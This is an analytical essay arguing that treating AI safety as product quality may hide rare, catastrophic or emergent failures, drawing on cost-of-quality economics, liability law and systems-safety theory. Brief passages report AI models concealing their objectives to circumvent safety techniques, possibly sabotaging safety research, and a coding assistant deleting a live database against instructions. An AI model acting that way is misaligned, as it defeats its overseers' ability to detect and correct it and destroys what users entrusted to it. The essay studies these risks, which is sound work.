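# Does Treating AI Safety as Product Quality Hide the Most Serious Failures?

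## What does it mean to treat AI safety as product quality?

AI safety aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, from a chatbot's abusive reply to the loss of human control over very capable machines. Product quality, an older idea from manufacturing, is how well a product meets its specification and satisfies its users. In the 2020s the companies that build and sell AI models began to treat safety as part of product quality. They publish a model's safety score beside its accuracy and price, discuss safety with customers, weigh it against other goals, and assign it to the teams that already check products before release. This has an obvious benefit, since work that is measured and funded tends to get done. The objection is that methods made for common, mild faults may hide failures that are rare, catastrophic, or caused by interactions between parts that each work properly.

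Microsoft's customer guide to Foundry, its online service for choosing and running AI models, describes a table of models with columns for quality, safety, throughput (how fast a model produces text) and estimated cost. Buyers can sort by any column. If a hospital's purchasing team sorts by safety and finds a model near the top that also does well on quality, the team has learned something true about the model, but how much depends on what "safety" means in that column.

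### Quality, safety, hazard and severity

A product has quality when it conforms to its specification and satisfies its users. A kitchen gas boiler conforms if it meets its specification for the temperature of the water, the gas it burns and the noise it makes. It satisfies its users if they are glad they bought it. A boiler can meet its specification exactly and still leave its owners dissatisfied.

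Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses, such as death or injury. System safety engineers treat it as a property of a whole system in its setting, which here means the boiler, its flue and the room around it. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are unfavourable. Carbon monoxide in the kitchen is a hazard because it can kill someone who falls asleep there. Severity is how much harm a failure does when it occurs, not how often it occurs, so poisoning is a failure of the highest severity even though it is much rarer than a lukewarm shower, which does little harm.

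Now suppose the owners seal the windows against draughts and fit a powerful extractor fan over the cooker. Some older boilers draw their air from the room, and in a tightly sealed kitchen the fan can lower the air pressure enough to pull exhaust back down the flue. The boiler, fan and windows all meet their specifications, so an inspector who tested each one separately would find nothing wrong. A survey of owners would mostly produce complaints about lukewarm showers.

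The international standard for software quality now includes safety. ISO/IEC (2023), the second edition of standard 25010, added it to the list of quality characteristics, which now number nine according to Standards New Zealand's *ISO/IEC 25010:2023*. The 2011 edition did not list safety, an omission that arc42, a software architecture site, had criticized. Under safety, the new edition lists operational constraint, risk identification, fail safe, hazard warning and safe integration. Judging by its name, safe integration concerns how a product is combined with others, so a quality model can cover accidents like the one with the boiler and the fan. The standard also advises developers to specify, measure and evaluate quality characteristics "whenever possible", so a company can follow the advice faithfully and still measure only the parts of safety that are easy to measure.

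### Four practices under one name

People who speak of treating safety as quality may mean any of four things, and the four do not carry the same dangers.

Microsoft's table treats safety as one score among several. In June 2025, Liu (2025), in *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry*, announced the safety ranking as a criterion "alongside quality, cost, and throughput", along with a chart that plots safety against quality. Liu suggested using the chart to find either the safest model at a given level of quality or the best performer that meets a safety threshold. A threshold rules out any model that fails on safety, however well it does on other measures, whereas a buyer who fixes the level of quality first has to accept whatever safety is available at that level.

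The score is based on a single test set, HarmBench, whose prompts ask a model for harmful things. The prompts fall into seven categories, including bullying, false information, copyright violations, computer break-ins, and the making of chemical or biological weapons.

Microsoft measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, which it calls the attack success rate, and combines the rates for three groups of prompts, one of which consists of copyright violations. A lower rate is better. Reproducing a copyrighted text and explaining how to make a nerve agent both raise the combined rate, so a buyer who sees only that figure cannot tell which kind of failure raised it.

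In the spring of 2026 the rankings were still in preview, Microsoft's term for a feature that it does not recommend for production use. By then Microsoft's technical notes explained that testers put the HarmBench requests to the model directly, without any attack strategy, and switch off Foundry's guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Despite its name, the attack success rate therefore measures how a model without those filters responds to people who ask openly for something harmful. It does not measure how the model responds to people who disguise the request, or how it would behave in the hospital, where it would run with filters on and be connected to the hospital's own records and software. That combination could be safer or more dangerous than the model alone.

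Two other tests have rankings separate from the main score. ToxiGen measures how well a model recognises hate speech. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) measures what a model knows about sensitive topics in biology, chemistry and computer security, and a higher score is worse. Foundry's quality index includes ChemBench, a chemistry test on which a higher score is better. A model that learns more chemistry may therefore rise in the quality index while getting a worse WMDP score, which the buyer has to open a separate ranking to see.

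Microsoft openly acknowledges the limits of these benchmarks. Liu wrote that no single open benchmark can represent the full range of model safety, and that such tests can overestimate or underestimate how a model performs in the real world. The 2026 technical notes repeat this caution, but on a separate page from the guide that explains the table to buyers.

Safety can also help sell a product, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best-known example. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, called safety "a persuasive selling point" for business customers, many of whom felt that Claude was harder than its rivals to push into giving bioweapon instructions, revealing company secrets or producing hate speech. A partnerships manager at the software company Salesforce told Kahn that its clients in finance and health care had pressed for closer ties with Anthropic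 because they thought Claude was more secure. Kahn added that independent safety benchmarks supported this view, so the scores also helped make the case for buying Claude.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Kahn that "businesses value trust and reliability", and Kate Jensen, who runs its business in the Americas, emphasized whether the model does what the customer asked. Engineers define reliability similarly, as the probability that a component or system performs its specified function for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety engineers have long disputed that reliability amounts to safety. Of the dangers Kahn lists, a leaked secret would hurt the customer who pays for the model, whereas a bioweapon would hurt strangers. The sales argument for safety is therefore probably strongest where the buyer bears the loss, but this is an inference from incentives, and whether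 markets do reward safety is an empirical question.

Within three months Amodei was instead describing safety as a cost to be balanced. Fortune (2026) reported an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in which he spoke of "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that Anthropic made things harder for itself with "all this safety stuff we do". Both accounts can be true if some safety work brings in customers and some only adds expense. Filters that stop a chatbot from leaking secrets probably pay for themselves, but research into whether a future model might deceive its makers probably doesn't, at least not soon, and it has to compete for money and staff with everything else the company could do. Manufacturers have a standard method for balancing such costs, which is to add up what they spend on preventing defects, looking for them and paying for them.

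Finally, safety can be a task for product teams and their quality system. The fullest example is *Article 17* of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system, meaning a documented set of policies, procedures and instructions that keeps the product in line with the Act. The article lists thirteen required parts. Several are common in manufacturing, such as design control, quality assurance and record-keeping. Others are safety work, such as a risk management system, monitoring after the product is on sale, procedures for reporting serious incidents, and a framework that sets out which managers and staff are accountable for what. Smaller providers may do all this on a smaller scale, provided they keep the rigour and level of protection that the Act demands.

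"High-risk" is a legal category that depends largely on how a system is used. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), a notice from the European standards bodies, gives hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement as examples. The general-purpose models behind popular chatbots come under a separate chapter of the Act. Article 17 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed it. That regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU product safety law already covers. At the end of 2026, there is therefore no enforcement record for judging Article 17.

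The standard that supports the article, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. Its draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), gives "quality" an unusual meaning: compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers, including those that address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition does not include customer satisfaction. Once the EU's Official Journal cites the standard, the law firm CMS explains, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. Quality in this sense is very different from a sortable column, because a provider cannot make up for a missing incident procedure with a faster model. But compliance still means conforming to a specification, even one that legislators helped write, and the boiler, the fan and the windows also conformed to their specifications.

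### The charge in three parts

Critics argue that these practices miss failures that are rare, catastrophic or emergent, and that good results elsewhere help to hide these failures.

Ordinary tests and customer complaints barely detect rare failures. Much quality work relies on faults being frequent enough to notice. A fault that annoys thousands of users produces thousands of reports, and somebody fixes it. A fault that appears in one conversation in ten million may never turn up in tests that use a fixed list of prompts, but a popular chatbot could still produce it every day.

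Catastrophic failures are hard to treat as a quality problem because of their severity. A success rate counts failures regardless of how bad they are, and a company's accounts record the losses that fall on the company. Some possible losses are too large for either measure. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It is hard to place such a loss on a chart that trades safety against quality.

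Emergent failures appear only in the whole system or in use, so testing parts one at a time cannot find them. The clearest case is an interaction accident, in which parts that each work as specified combine unsafely. The prospectus contains an example specific to AI. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research. If a model in internal use were misaligned, acting on goals its makers did not intend, it could undermine that research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. A list of prompts that tests one model at a time does not test this loop. Nolan noted that Anthropic also told investors its models have become better at circumventing some safety techniques, in part by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result.

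Lawyers draft risk disclosures partly to protect a company from later lawsuits, so these warnings are poor evidence of how likely the events are. Readers also disagreed about their tone. Nolan thought they were perhaps the wildest any company had made before going public. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows the AI industry, objected that existential risk got only a brief mention and that alignment problems were "mostly treated as prosaic". This complaint is close to the charge that treating safety as product quality hides the most serious failures, since it implies that a company can name a catastrophe and still treat it as an ordinary business risk.

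The boiler accident was rare, deadly and emergent, but failures often have only some of these properties, and each property needs a different remedy. A larger sample of test prompts helps with rare failures, but not with failures that no single model exhibits. Weighting failures by severity helps only with those that somebody has already thought of.

Treating safety as product quality hides a failure if good figures lead people to look less hard for it or act on it later. Missing a failure is not enough, since every method misses something, and Microsoft admits that its own score does too. Evidence of hiding would be cases where quality measures looked good while a rare, catastrophic or emergent failure was developing, and relying on those measures delayed its discovery or repair. Evidence against it would be cases where ordinary quality work caught such failures early, or where organisations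 that kept safety separate from quality missed them just as often.

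## What does a cost-of-quality calculation leave out?

The manufacturers' method of balancing the costs of quality sorts them into four kinds. Two American quality engineers, Joseph Juran and Armand Feigenbaum, developed the method, now called the prevention-appraisal-failure model, in the 1950s. *A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices* (Schiffauerova and Thomson, 2006) found that it was the most common way of calculating the cost of quality, although most quality programmes did not calculate that cost.

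Suppose a company sells online shops an AI assistant that answers questions about orders and refunds. Prevention costs are what the company spends to keep defects from arising, for example by removing out-of-date refund rules from the model's training material. Appraisal costs are what it spends to look for defects, for example by running thousands of test questions before each release. If the tests reveal that a new version invents refund policies, the costs of retraining it and postponing the release are internal failure costs, because the failure was caught before the product reached a customer. If nobody catches the fault and a shopper relies on an invented policy, the company pays for the refund, the complaint and perhaps a lost client, which are external failure costs.

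### Juran's optimum and Crosby's answer

Prevention and appraisal together make up the cost of control. Write q for the share of answers that are right, K(q) for the cost of control and F(q) for the cost of failure. Control gets dearer as q rises, because the last few mistakes are the hardest to find, while failure gets cheaper. The total is

C(q) = K(q) + F(q)

and in Juran's classical model it is lowest where K′(q) = −F′(q), the point at which another dollar of control saves exactly one dollar of failure.

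Suppose the assistant answers 100 million questions a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and each mistake costs the company $5 in refunds and staff time. The 100,000 mistakes then cost $500,000 a year. The company spends $300,000 on control, and halving the error rate would cost another $400,000 a year but save only $250,000. By Juran's reasoning, the company should leave the error rate alone and budget for the mistakes.

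Accepting some risk is sensible for $5 mistakes, and safety engineers reason in the same way. Korsten, Franchini and Van Coile (2026), in *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, look for the design that minimises the cost of fire protection plus the expected losses from fire, which gives the same condition as Juran's. They cite a warehouse study in which a well-chosen number of fire-resistant compartments gave a higher net benefit than either fewer compartments or a high level of compartmentation with sprinklers added.

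Some accounts, such as Martin's *The Quality Cost Conformance Model*, put the optimum where control costs equal failure costs. That holds only for cost curves of particular shapes. In the cheaper of the company's two options above, one of these costs is $300,000 and the other is $500,000. The distinction matters because a firm that aims for equality will cut its control spending whenever failures have been few.

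Philip Crosby, who ran the quality system at the conglomerate ITT, held that the only acceptable number of defects was zero. In *I'm the guru who was wrong*, an interview with Cabanis-Brewin (1997), he mocked managers who feared that the inspection and rework needed to make flawless cars would bankrupt them. His answer was "just learn how to make the damn things right". He measured success by the price of nonconformance, which is what a firm pays for failing to meet its own requirements.

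The dispute about the optimum was also partly about what the calculation left out. According to Martin, Crosby and other critics thought that Juran's calculation understated the cost of failure because it ignored or underestimated the customers a firm loses. With lost sales included, failure might cost so much that further improvement would always pay for itself.

Juran modified his position in the 1988 edition of his handbook. Keller and Pyzdek (2013), in *Goal of Quality Cost System*, reproduce two diagrams from that edition, the classical one and a new one in which perfection can be the cheapest level of quality. Their example is a well-made stamping die, which can turn out millions of parts with virtually no errors. Godfrey, who headed the Juran Institute when he wrote *Cost of Quality Revisited*, recalled that he and others at Bell Laboratories had found too many cases in which changing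 a process moved the optimum dramatically. Better statistical control on the production line, with less final inspection, gave higher quality for less money. Many people therefore asked why they should look for the lowest point on a cost curve that they could shift. *Quality Improvement and Learning in Productive Systems* offered a formal reconciliation in which the best level of quality keeps rising over time if experience with quality work makes control cheaper.

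Most of the data support Crosby's side. Ittner (1996), in *Exploratory Evidence on the Behavior of Quality Costs*, studied 49 manufacturing units of 21 companies and found that most units kept reducing their failure costs without spending more on prevention and appraisal. Plewa, Kaiser and Hartmann (2016), in *Is quality still free?*, found lower total costs at higher quality levels, with no significant rise in control costs. Carr and Ponemon's study of pulp and paper mills is an exception. As summarised on the Management And Accounting Web, it found a trade-off between control spending and external failure. The larger studies are correlational, so good management may explain both the quality and the savings.

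This is encouraging for an AI company because it suggests that work on common faults can pay for itself. But these studies rely on costs that firms recorded, and neither school offers much guidance on severity. Cabanis-Brewin's article reprints a magazine's list of what 99.9% accuracy would mean in various trades. The list includes nearly 2.5 million magazines a year with the wrong cover and 12 babies a day given to the wrong parents. Zero defects forbids both errors equally. Juran's method would rank them by cost, but only if the hospital could put a figure on giving a baby to the wrong parents.

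### A catastrophe missing from the books

Suppose the shopping assistant also has a 1 in 500 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe that costs society $10 billion, perhaps because somebody uses it to bring down a payment network. These figures are invented. The expected cost is $10 billion divided by 500, or $20 million a year, which is 40 times what the company loses on wrong answers.

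The company's accounts will almost certainly show no sign of this, because the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is (1 − 1/500)¹⁰, or about 98%. A manager who ranks problems by what they cost over the past decade will then put the wrong answers first, at $5 million, and the catastrophe last, at nothing. Waiting longer hardly helps, since a catastrophe would become more likely than not only after about 346 years. If one did happen within the decade, the accounts would overstate the expected cost, because $10 billion spread over ten years is $1 billion a year, 50 times the true figure.

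This mistake comes from using past losses in place of expected ones, and a company could make it even if the whole $10 billion loss were its own. But most of the loss would fall on other people, a cost economists call an externality. Korsten and colleagues note that builders may spend too little on fire safety because neighbours and the public fire service bear part of the cost of a fire, and that a private calculation generally gives pollution no monetary value unless the law makes somebody pay for it. If no court could trace the collapse of the payment network to the assistant, the company's own expected loss would be close to zero, however far-sighted its managers were.

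The gap would remain even with perfect courts, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If the company has $1 billion, its own expected loss is $2 million a year, a tenth of society's. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) works out the consequences for "judgment proof" parties, people or firms that cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

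In Shavell's model, an injurer chooses a level of care that costs x and lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). The best level for society minimises x + p(x)L, where L is the loss. If the injurer is liable for every accident, has assets y smaller than L, and cares only about its expected costs, it minimises x + p(x)y. It therefore takes too little care, or none at all if y is small enough. It may also take on activities it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

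In the assistant's case, the company's expected loss from a catastrophe is $2 million a year, four times the $500,000 from other failures, so even a wholly selfish company ought to worry about the catastrophe first. Only accounts of past costs put the other failures first. The company's limited assets matter when it decides how much to spend. If a safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves the chance of catastrophe, it saves society an expected $10 million a year but saves the company only $1 million, so the company won't pay for it.

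Some harm cannot be undone. A $5 refund puts the shopper roughly back where she started, but no payment can do that for someone who dies. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Economic aspects of occupational health and safety* gives the example of lifelong pain from an accident at work, a cost that people can identify and sometimes measure but cannot put a value on. A calculation in dollars has to assign such harm a price anyway or leave it out.

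The usual way of improving quality also fails when harm is irreversible. Keller and Pyzdek describe firms lowering their costs by finding and removing the root causes of quality problems, and Godfrey adds that companies in the 1980s cut the cost of each failure by making products easier to repair. Both methods work best when a firm can survive its first failures and learn from them. In the example, the chance of at least one catastrophe over fifty years is nearly 10%. The loss in any given year is either nothing or $10 billion, so no year would have the average loss of $20 million.

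### When firms applied the scheme to safety

In a 2004 article in *Professional Safety*, Behm, Veltri and Kleinsorge applied the four categories to workplace injuries. They asked two companies to reconstruct three years of spending on ergonomics, which means fitting desks, tools and tasks to workers. They counted staff training courses as prevention, checks prompted by a worker's discomfort as detection (their word for appraisal), and compensation for injured workers as internal failure.

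At Company A, a finance department with about 1,600 employees, the scheme worked as its designers would hope. The company had mostly reacted to injuries until it decided to inspect and modify every workstation. Over the three years, spending on prevention and detection rose from 8 cents to 46 cents per $100,000 of operating costs, while failure costs fell from $2.48 to $1.43. A safety manager could use those figures to ask a finance director for more money.

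Company B, a light manufacturer with about 300 employees, spent 50 cents per $100,000 on prevention and detection in one year and 65 cents in the next, while its failure costs were 29 and 32 cents. Behm and colleagues applied the rule that the two costs should be equal, and observed that anyone with only those two years of data might have considered cutting prevention and detection to match. In the third year failure costs rose to 73 cents, which the company attributed to one large compensation claim. The risk of such a claim had also existed in the first two years, and the cut would not have removed it.

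The case has only three data points, and nobody carried out the cut. But a single injury was enough to show that a real set of accounts can make protection look excessive just before it proves inadequate.

Neither company reported any external failure costs, which in this scheme include fines and damage to a firm's reputation. The scheme counts an injured worker's compensation claim as an internal failure cost, but it has no entry for pain or lost prospects that compensation does not cover. Behm and colleagues acknowledged that if preventing an injury costs more than the injury costs the firm, the investment makes no financial sense, though it may still make sense on humane and ethical grounds.

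A much larger Finnish study suggests that safety managers should not rely too heavily on profit to justify prevention. *Promoting prevention with economic arguments* compared companies' spending on preventive occupational health services with their profitability two and four years later, and found no sign that the spending raised profits. When the researchers measured spending as a share of turnover, its association with profitability was negative in all ten of their models and statistically significant in nine. The models explained little of the variation in profits, and they cannot show whether the services protected workers' health. But a company that funded prevention only when it visibly raised profits would have found little reason in these results to fund any.

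### Putting the catastrophe back in

A defender of the quality approach can reply that all this is an argument for better accounting. Juran's equation doesn't limit F(q) to costs already paid. A firm can add the expected costs of catastrophes, and the law can make the firm care about them. In *Non-Safety Costs*, Micheli, Cagno and colleagues (2020) proposed a method for estimating the costs of poor workplace safety before accidents happen, and applied it in small and medium-sized Italian industrial firms. Behm and colleagues suggested something similar for injuries that had not yet happened at Company B.

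The reply is right in principle, and a rough estimate is enough for setting priorities. The catastrophe has a higher expected cost to society than the wrong answers as long as its yearly chance is above 1 in 20,000. An analyst who put the chance at 1 in 5,000 when it was really 1 in 500 would still rank the two correctly. Deciding how much to spend takes a more precise estimate. At 1 in 500, the $5 million safeguard saves society $10 million, but at 1 in 5,000 it saves only $1 million. How to estimate such a small probability is a separate problem.

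Ordinary financial accounts leave out unlikely catastrophes. Behm and colleagues describe a rule under which a firm records a possible future loss in its financial statements only if the loss is more than 50% likely and the firm can reasonably estimate its size. A catastrophe with a 1 in 500 chance is far below that threshold, so somebody has to keep separate figures that include it and persuade managers to act on them.

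For harm to others to appear in the calculation, someone must also make the company pay for it. Korsten and colleagues compared three liability rules for fire. Strict liability, under which the builder pays even if it was not careless, did the most to align private decisions with society's interest. Liability based on whether the builder had shown professional diligence also helped. Liability based only on whether the builder had followed a prescriptive code did not, and it led to designs that were worse for society. An AI developer that could escape liability by pointing to a checklist would have a similar incentive to do no more than the checklist required.

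In Shavell's analysis, negligence works better than strict liability when a company cannot pay in full for the harm it causes, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable under negligence. Suppose a court would count the $5 million safeguard as proper care. Under strict liability, the safeguard pays for itself only if the company has more than $5 billion to lose, whereas under negligence $2.5 billion is enough, provided the court knows what proper care is. A company with $1 billion would skip the safeguard under either rule.

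Insurance could supply the missing money, but a firm with limited assets has little reason to buy it. At a fair price, $10 billion of cover in the example would cost $20 million a year, and $18 million of that would pay for losses the company would never otherwise bear. The obvious remedy is compulsory cover. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that insurance requirements tend to improve the incentive to reduce risk when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, but weaken it when insurers cannot.

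So an AI insurer would need a way to tell how careful a developer is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that insurers base premiums partly on performance evaluations and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. That could reward careful developers, but the risk of a catastrophe that the tests could not detect would be missing from the premium too.

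There are also limits to what insurers can cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a classical list of conditions for an insurable risk, including that losses occur at random, that someone can assess their probability and severity, and that the largest possible loss is bounded. AI makes all three harder to meet. Trout and colleagues, many of whom work in the insurance industry, report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from many customers at once. They also think the technology changes too fast for statistics on past claims to stay useful.

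They write that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls, unpriced, under insurance policies written for other purposes, and that insurers have begun to exclude it. They believe explicit cover could reach the billions by 2030 if the industry cooperates. For the largest dangers, such as biological weapons or loss of control over AI systems, they expect the world to need special institutions, which might include a mutual insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops.

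*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) restates a proposal to make developers' liability for a narrow class of catastrophic accidents strict, exclusive and limited. The limit would give insurers the bounded loss they need, but it would also cap what the company pays, just as limited assets would. With a cap of $2 billion, the developer of the assistant would face an expected cost of at most $4 million a year, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $16 million.

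## Can a system be reliable and still be unsafe?

In a cost-of-quality calculation, even one that includes catastrophes, the costs begin only when something goes wrong with the product. The boiler accident does not fit this pattern, because the boiler, the fan and the windows all met their specifications.

Leveson (2011), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that accidents can happen even when nothing fails. She considers the opposite belief one of the most pervasive in engineering. Reliability means performing as specified, so an engineer can measure a valve's reliability by opening and closing it 100,000 times and counting how often it sticks. That test cannot show that the valve is safe, because safety is a property of the whole system in its setting, including what runs through the pipe, what the rest of the plant is doing and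 who lives nearby. She concludes that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety, and that the two can conflict.

The argument relies on a strict definition of "failure", in which a product fails only when it does not do what its specification requires. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. This strict sense is the one that matters for a quality department, because testers need a specification to test against, though a critic might say that any product that hurts people has failed, whatever its specification says.

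### An accident in which every part worked

*A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) describes an accident at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that removed the heat. Its specification required it to leave the controls as they were and sound an alarm if a sensor reported a fault anywhere in the plant.

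One day a sensor reported that a gearbox was low on oil. The computer sounded the alarm and left the controls unchanged. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low and the reactor overheated. The relief valve lifted, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere.

The rule makes sense when the plant is running steadily, but it is dangerous just after the catalyst goes in, when the water flow has to keep rising. A more reliable computer would still have followed the rule, and an inspector who checked the computer against its specification would have passed it. The alarm rule and the cooling system were both sound, but they combined with bad timing to cause an interaction accident.

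Leveson's other main example is less clear-cut. Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999, had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Unfolding the legs also produced brief false signals. The software apparently registered one of these as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Leveson writes that the legs and the software both performed as specified. But according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, the specification required the software to ignore the false signals but didn't describe them, and the designers did not account for them properly. If so, the software arguably failed.

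A system test could have exposed the problem, but the engineers had wired the sensors incorrectly and did not repeat the test with the wiring corrected. The cause is also an inference, since SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that a review board found compelling evidence of an early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it. Whether a loss counts as an interaction accident can depend on how one reads a vague requirement. The reactor is the better example because its rule was clear and the computer followed it.

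### Harmless failures and dangerous successes

An unreliable part can be safe when the system around it compensates for its errors. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, notes that AI models used to forecast weather for aviation sometimes make wrong predictions. These errors can be costly, but they are typically acceptable because live measurements correct the forecast and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

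People can also be unreliable but safe. An operator who ignores a written procedure is unreliable by definition, but Leveson points out that operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring procedures that did not suit the circumstances. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, however, contributed to the 1979 accident by following their training.

A case in Leveson's slides *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* shows how reliability can conflict with safety. Navy aircraft were transporting missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and trying to fire a dummy missile. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile whenever the chosen one was badly placed, but nobody involved in the test knew this. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software, as designed, fired a better-placed live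 missile instead.

In combat, this feature would make a trigger pull more likely to launch a missile that can reach its target. In the test, a launcher that did nothing would have been less reliable but much safer. Reliability and safety can also conflict in a tank. Leveson and Stephanopoulos explain that raising a tank's burst pressure relative to its working pressure often makes an eventual rupture more dangerous. The stronger tank ruptures less often, but it may be under much higher pressure when it does.

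Reliability and safety conflict whenever a machine can either switch to a safe state or continue its job at greater risk. Customers usually prefer it to continue, and designers who build it to do so will get better results if they are judged by how often it completes its tasks.

### Safety as control

Engineers have traditionally explained accidents as chains of events. In one example from Leveson's slides, an airliner's cargo door fails, the floor collapses, the hydraulics fail and the aircraft crashes. To prevent such an accident, an engineer breaks the chain with a stronger door, a backup system or a barrier. But the reactor accident had no broken part to strengthen.

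Leveson therefore proposed a different accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) builds the model from constraints, control structures and process models.

A constraint is a limit that keeps the system out of danger, such as the requirement that the lander's engines stay on until it reached the ground. A control structure is everything that enforces the constraints, from software and operators up to managers, regulators and legislators. Each level directs the one below and needs information from it. A process model is a controller's representation of what it controls, such as the lander software's record of whether the craft had landed. If that model is wrong, a controller that works perfectly can do something disastrous.

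The slides list four ways for control to become unsafe. A necessary command may be missing, as when the reactor's computer did not increase the water. A command may be dangerous in itself. It may come too early or too late, as with the lander's engines. Or it may stop too soon or last too long. A broken component can cause any of these, but they can also happen when every component is working.

The model also applies to organisations. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. The province had closed a government water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the ministries responsible. Dulac and colleagues treat this as a loss of feedback. A private laboratory could have tested every sample correctly, and officials still might not have learned that the water was dangerous.

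Two other schools of thought have explained accidents in complex organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed one of them, normal accident theory, after Three Mile Island. He argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts can affect each other in unexpected ways (interactive complexity) and in which a change in one part quickly spreads to others (tight coupling). Extra safety devices may make things worse by adding complexity. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as a safety feature at the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build complex, tightly coupled systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

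Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more optimistic. They looked at groups that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as air traffic controllers and aircraft carrier crews, and credited their shared goals, training, learning and backups. Dulac and colleagues object that these groups ran well-understood, loosely coupled systems. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay a landing.

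STAMP's developers reply to Perrow that backups are only one way to make a system safer. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its coupling. This is a good reply, but the developers are promoting their own model, and they support the reply mostly with accidents that had already happened. These cases show that STAMP can explain accidents that a search for broken parts would miss, but they are weaker evidence that using it prevents accidents.

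### A chatbot and a coding agent

Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, applied these ideas to the first International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts and published in January 2025. The report defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs and warned that no existing method could reliably prevent even plainly unsafe ones. Dobbe argues that this definition confuses the reliability of a model with the safety of a system that includes users, operators, rules and surroundings. Facial recognition can be both reliable and unsafe, because people with malicious intent can use an accurate system to target particular groups.

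Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes a related criticism of alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. Engineers would use the term "requirement" for a statement of what people want from a system. Safety also has to deal with harm that results when the system meets its requirements. For instance, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids crossing a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit.

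In some cases, the distinction between reliability and safety matters little. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of an Air Canada customer who asked the airline's chatbot about discounts for travel to a funeral. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the discount after travelling. A tribunal later held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages. A more reliable chatbot would have prevented the harm, which came from a wrong answer, though a system safety engineer might add that the airline could have referred such questions to its staff.

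Suppose a chatbot always gives the correct maximum dose of a common painkiller. That answer can help a nurse protect a patient, but it may endanger someone considering an overdose. The chatbot is equally reliable in both conversations, but its safety depends on who is asking, what else they have said and whether anyone can step in to help, as we would expect from Dobbe's argument.

Khlaaf's argument also applies if the designers only wanted the chatbot to give accurate medical answers. An alignment researcher could fairly object that the designers never intended to help anyone take an overdose, so the chatbot did not really meet their intent. But the designers' intentions can't affect how the chatbot handles an overdose unless they have thought of that possibility. For Khlaaf, this is why a system needs a risk assessment however good its designers' intentions are.

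The distinction is harder to draw for a coding agent, which can run commands as well as write text. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions forbidding it. The assistant was unreliable, did not do what its user intended, and was unsafe. Better alignment would have prevented the loss, so alignment can be a large part of safety. This is consistent with the view of Khlaaf, who also counts harm from failed attempts to meet an intention as a safety matter.

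Distinguishing reliability from safety helps developers choose a remedy. If an assistant with access to live data sometimes disobeys instructions, they could train it to follow them more consistently, or they could withhold the password to the data. Without the password, the assistant might disobey just as often but do far less damage.

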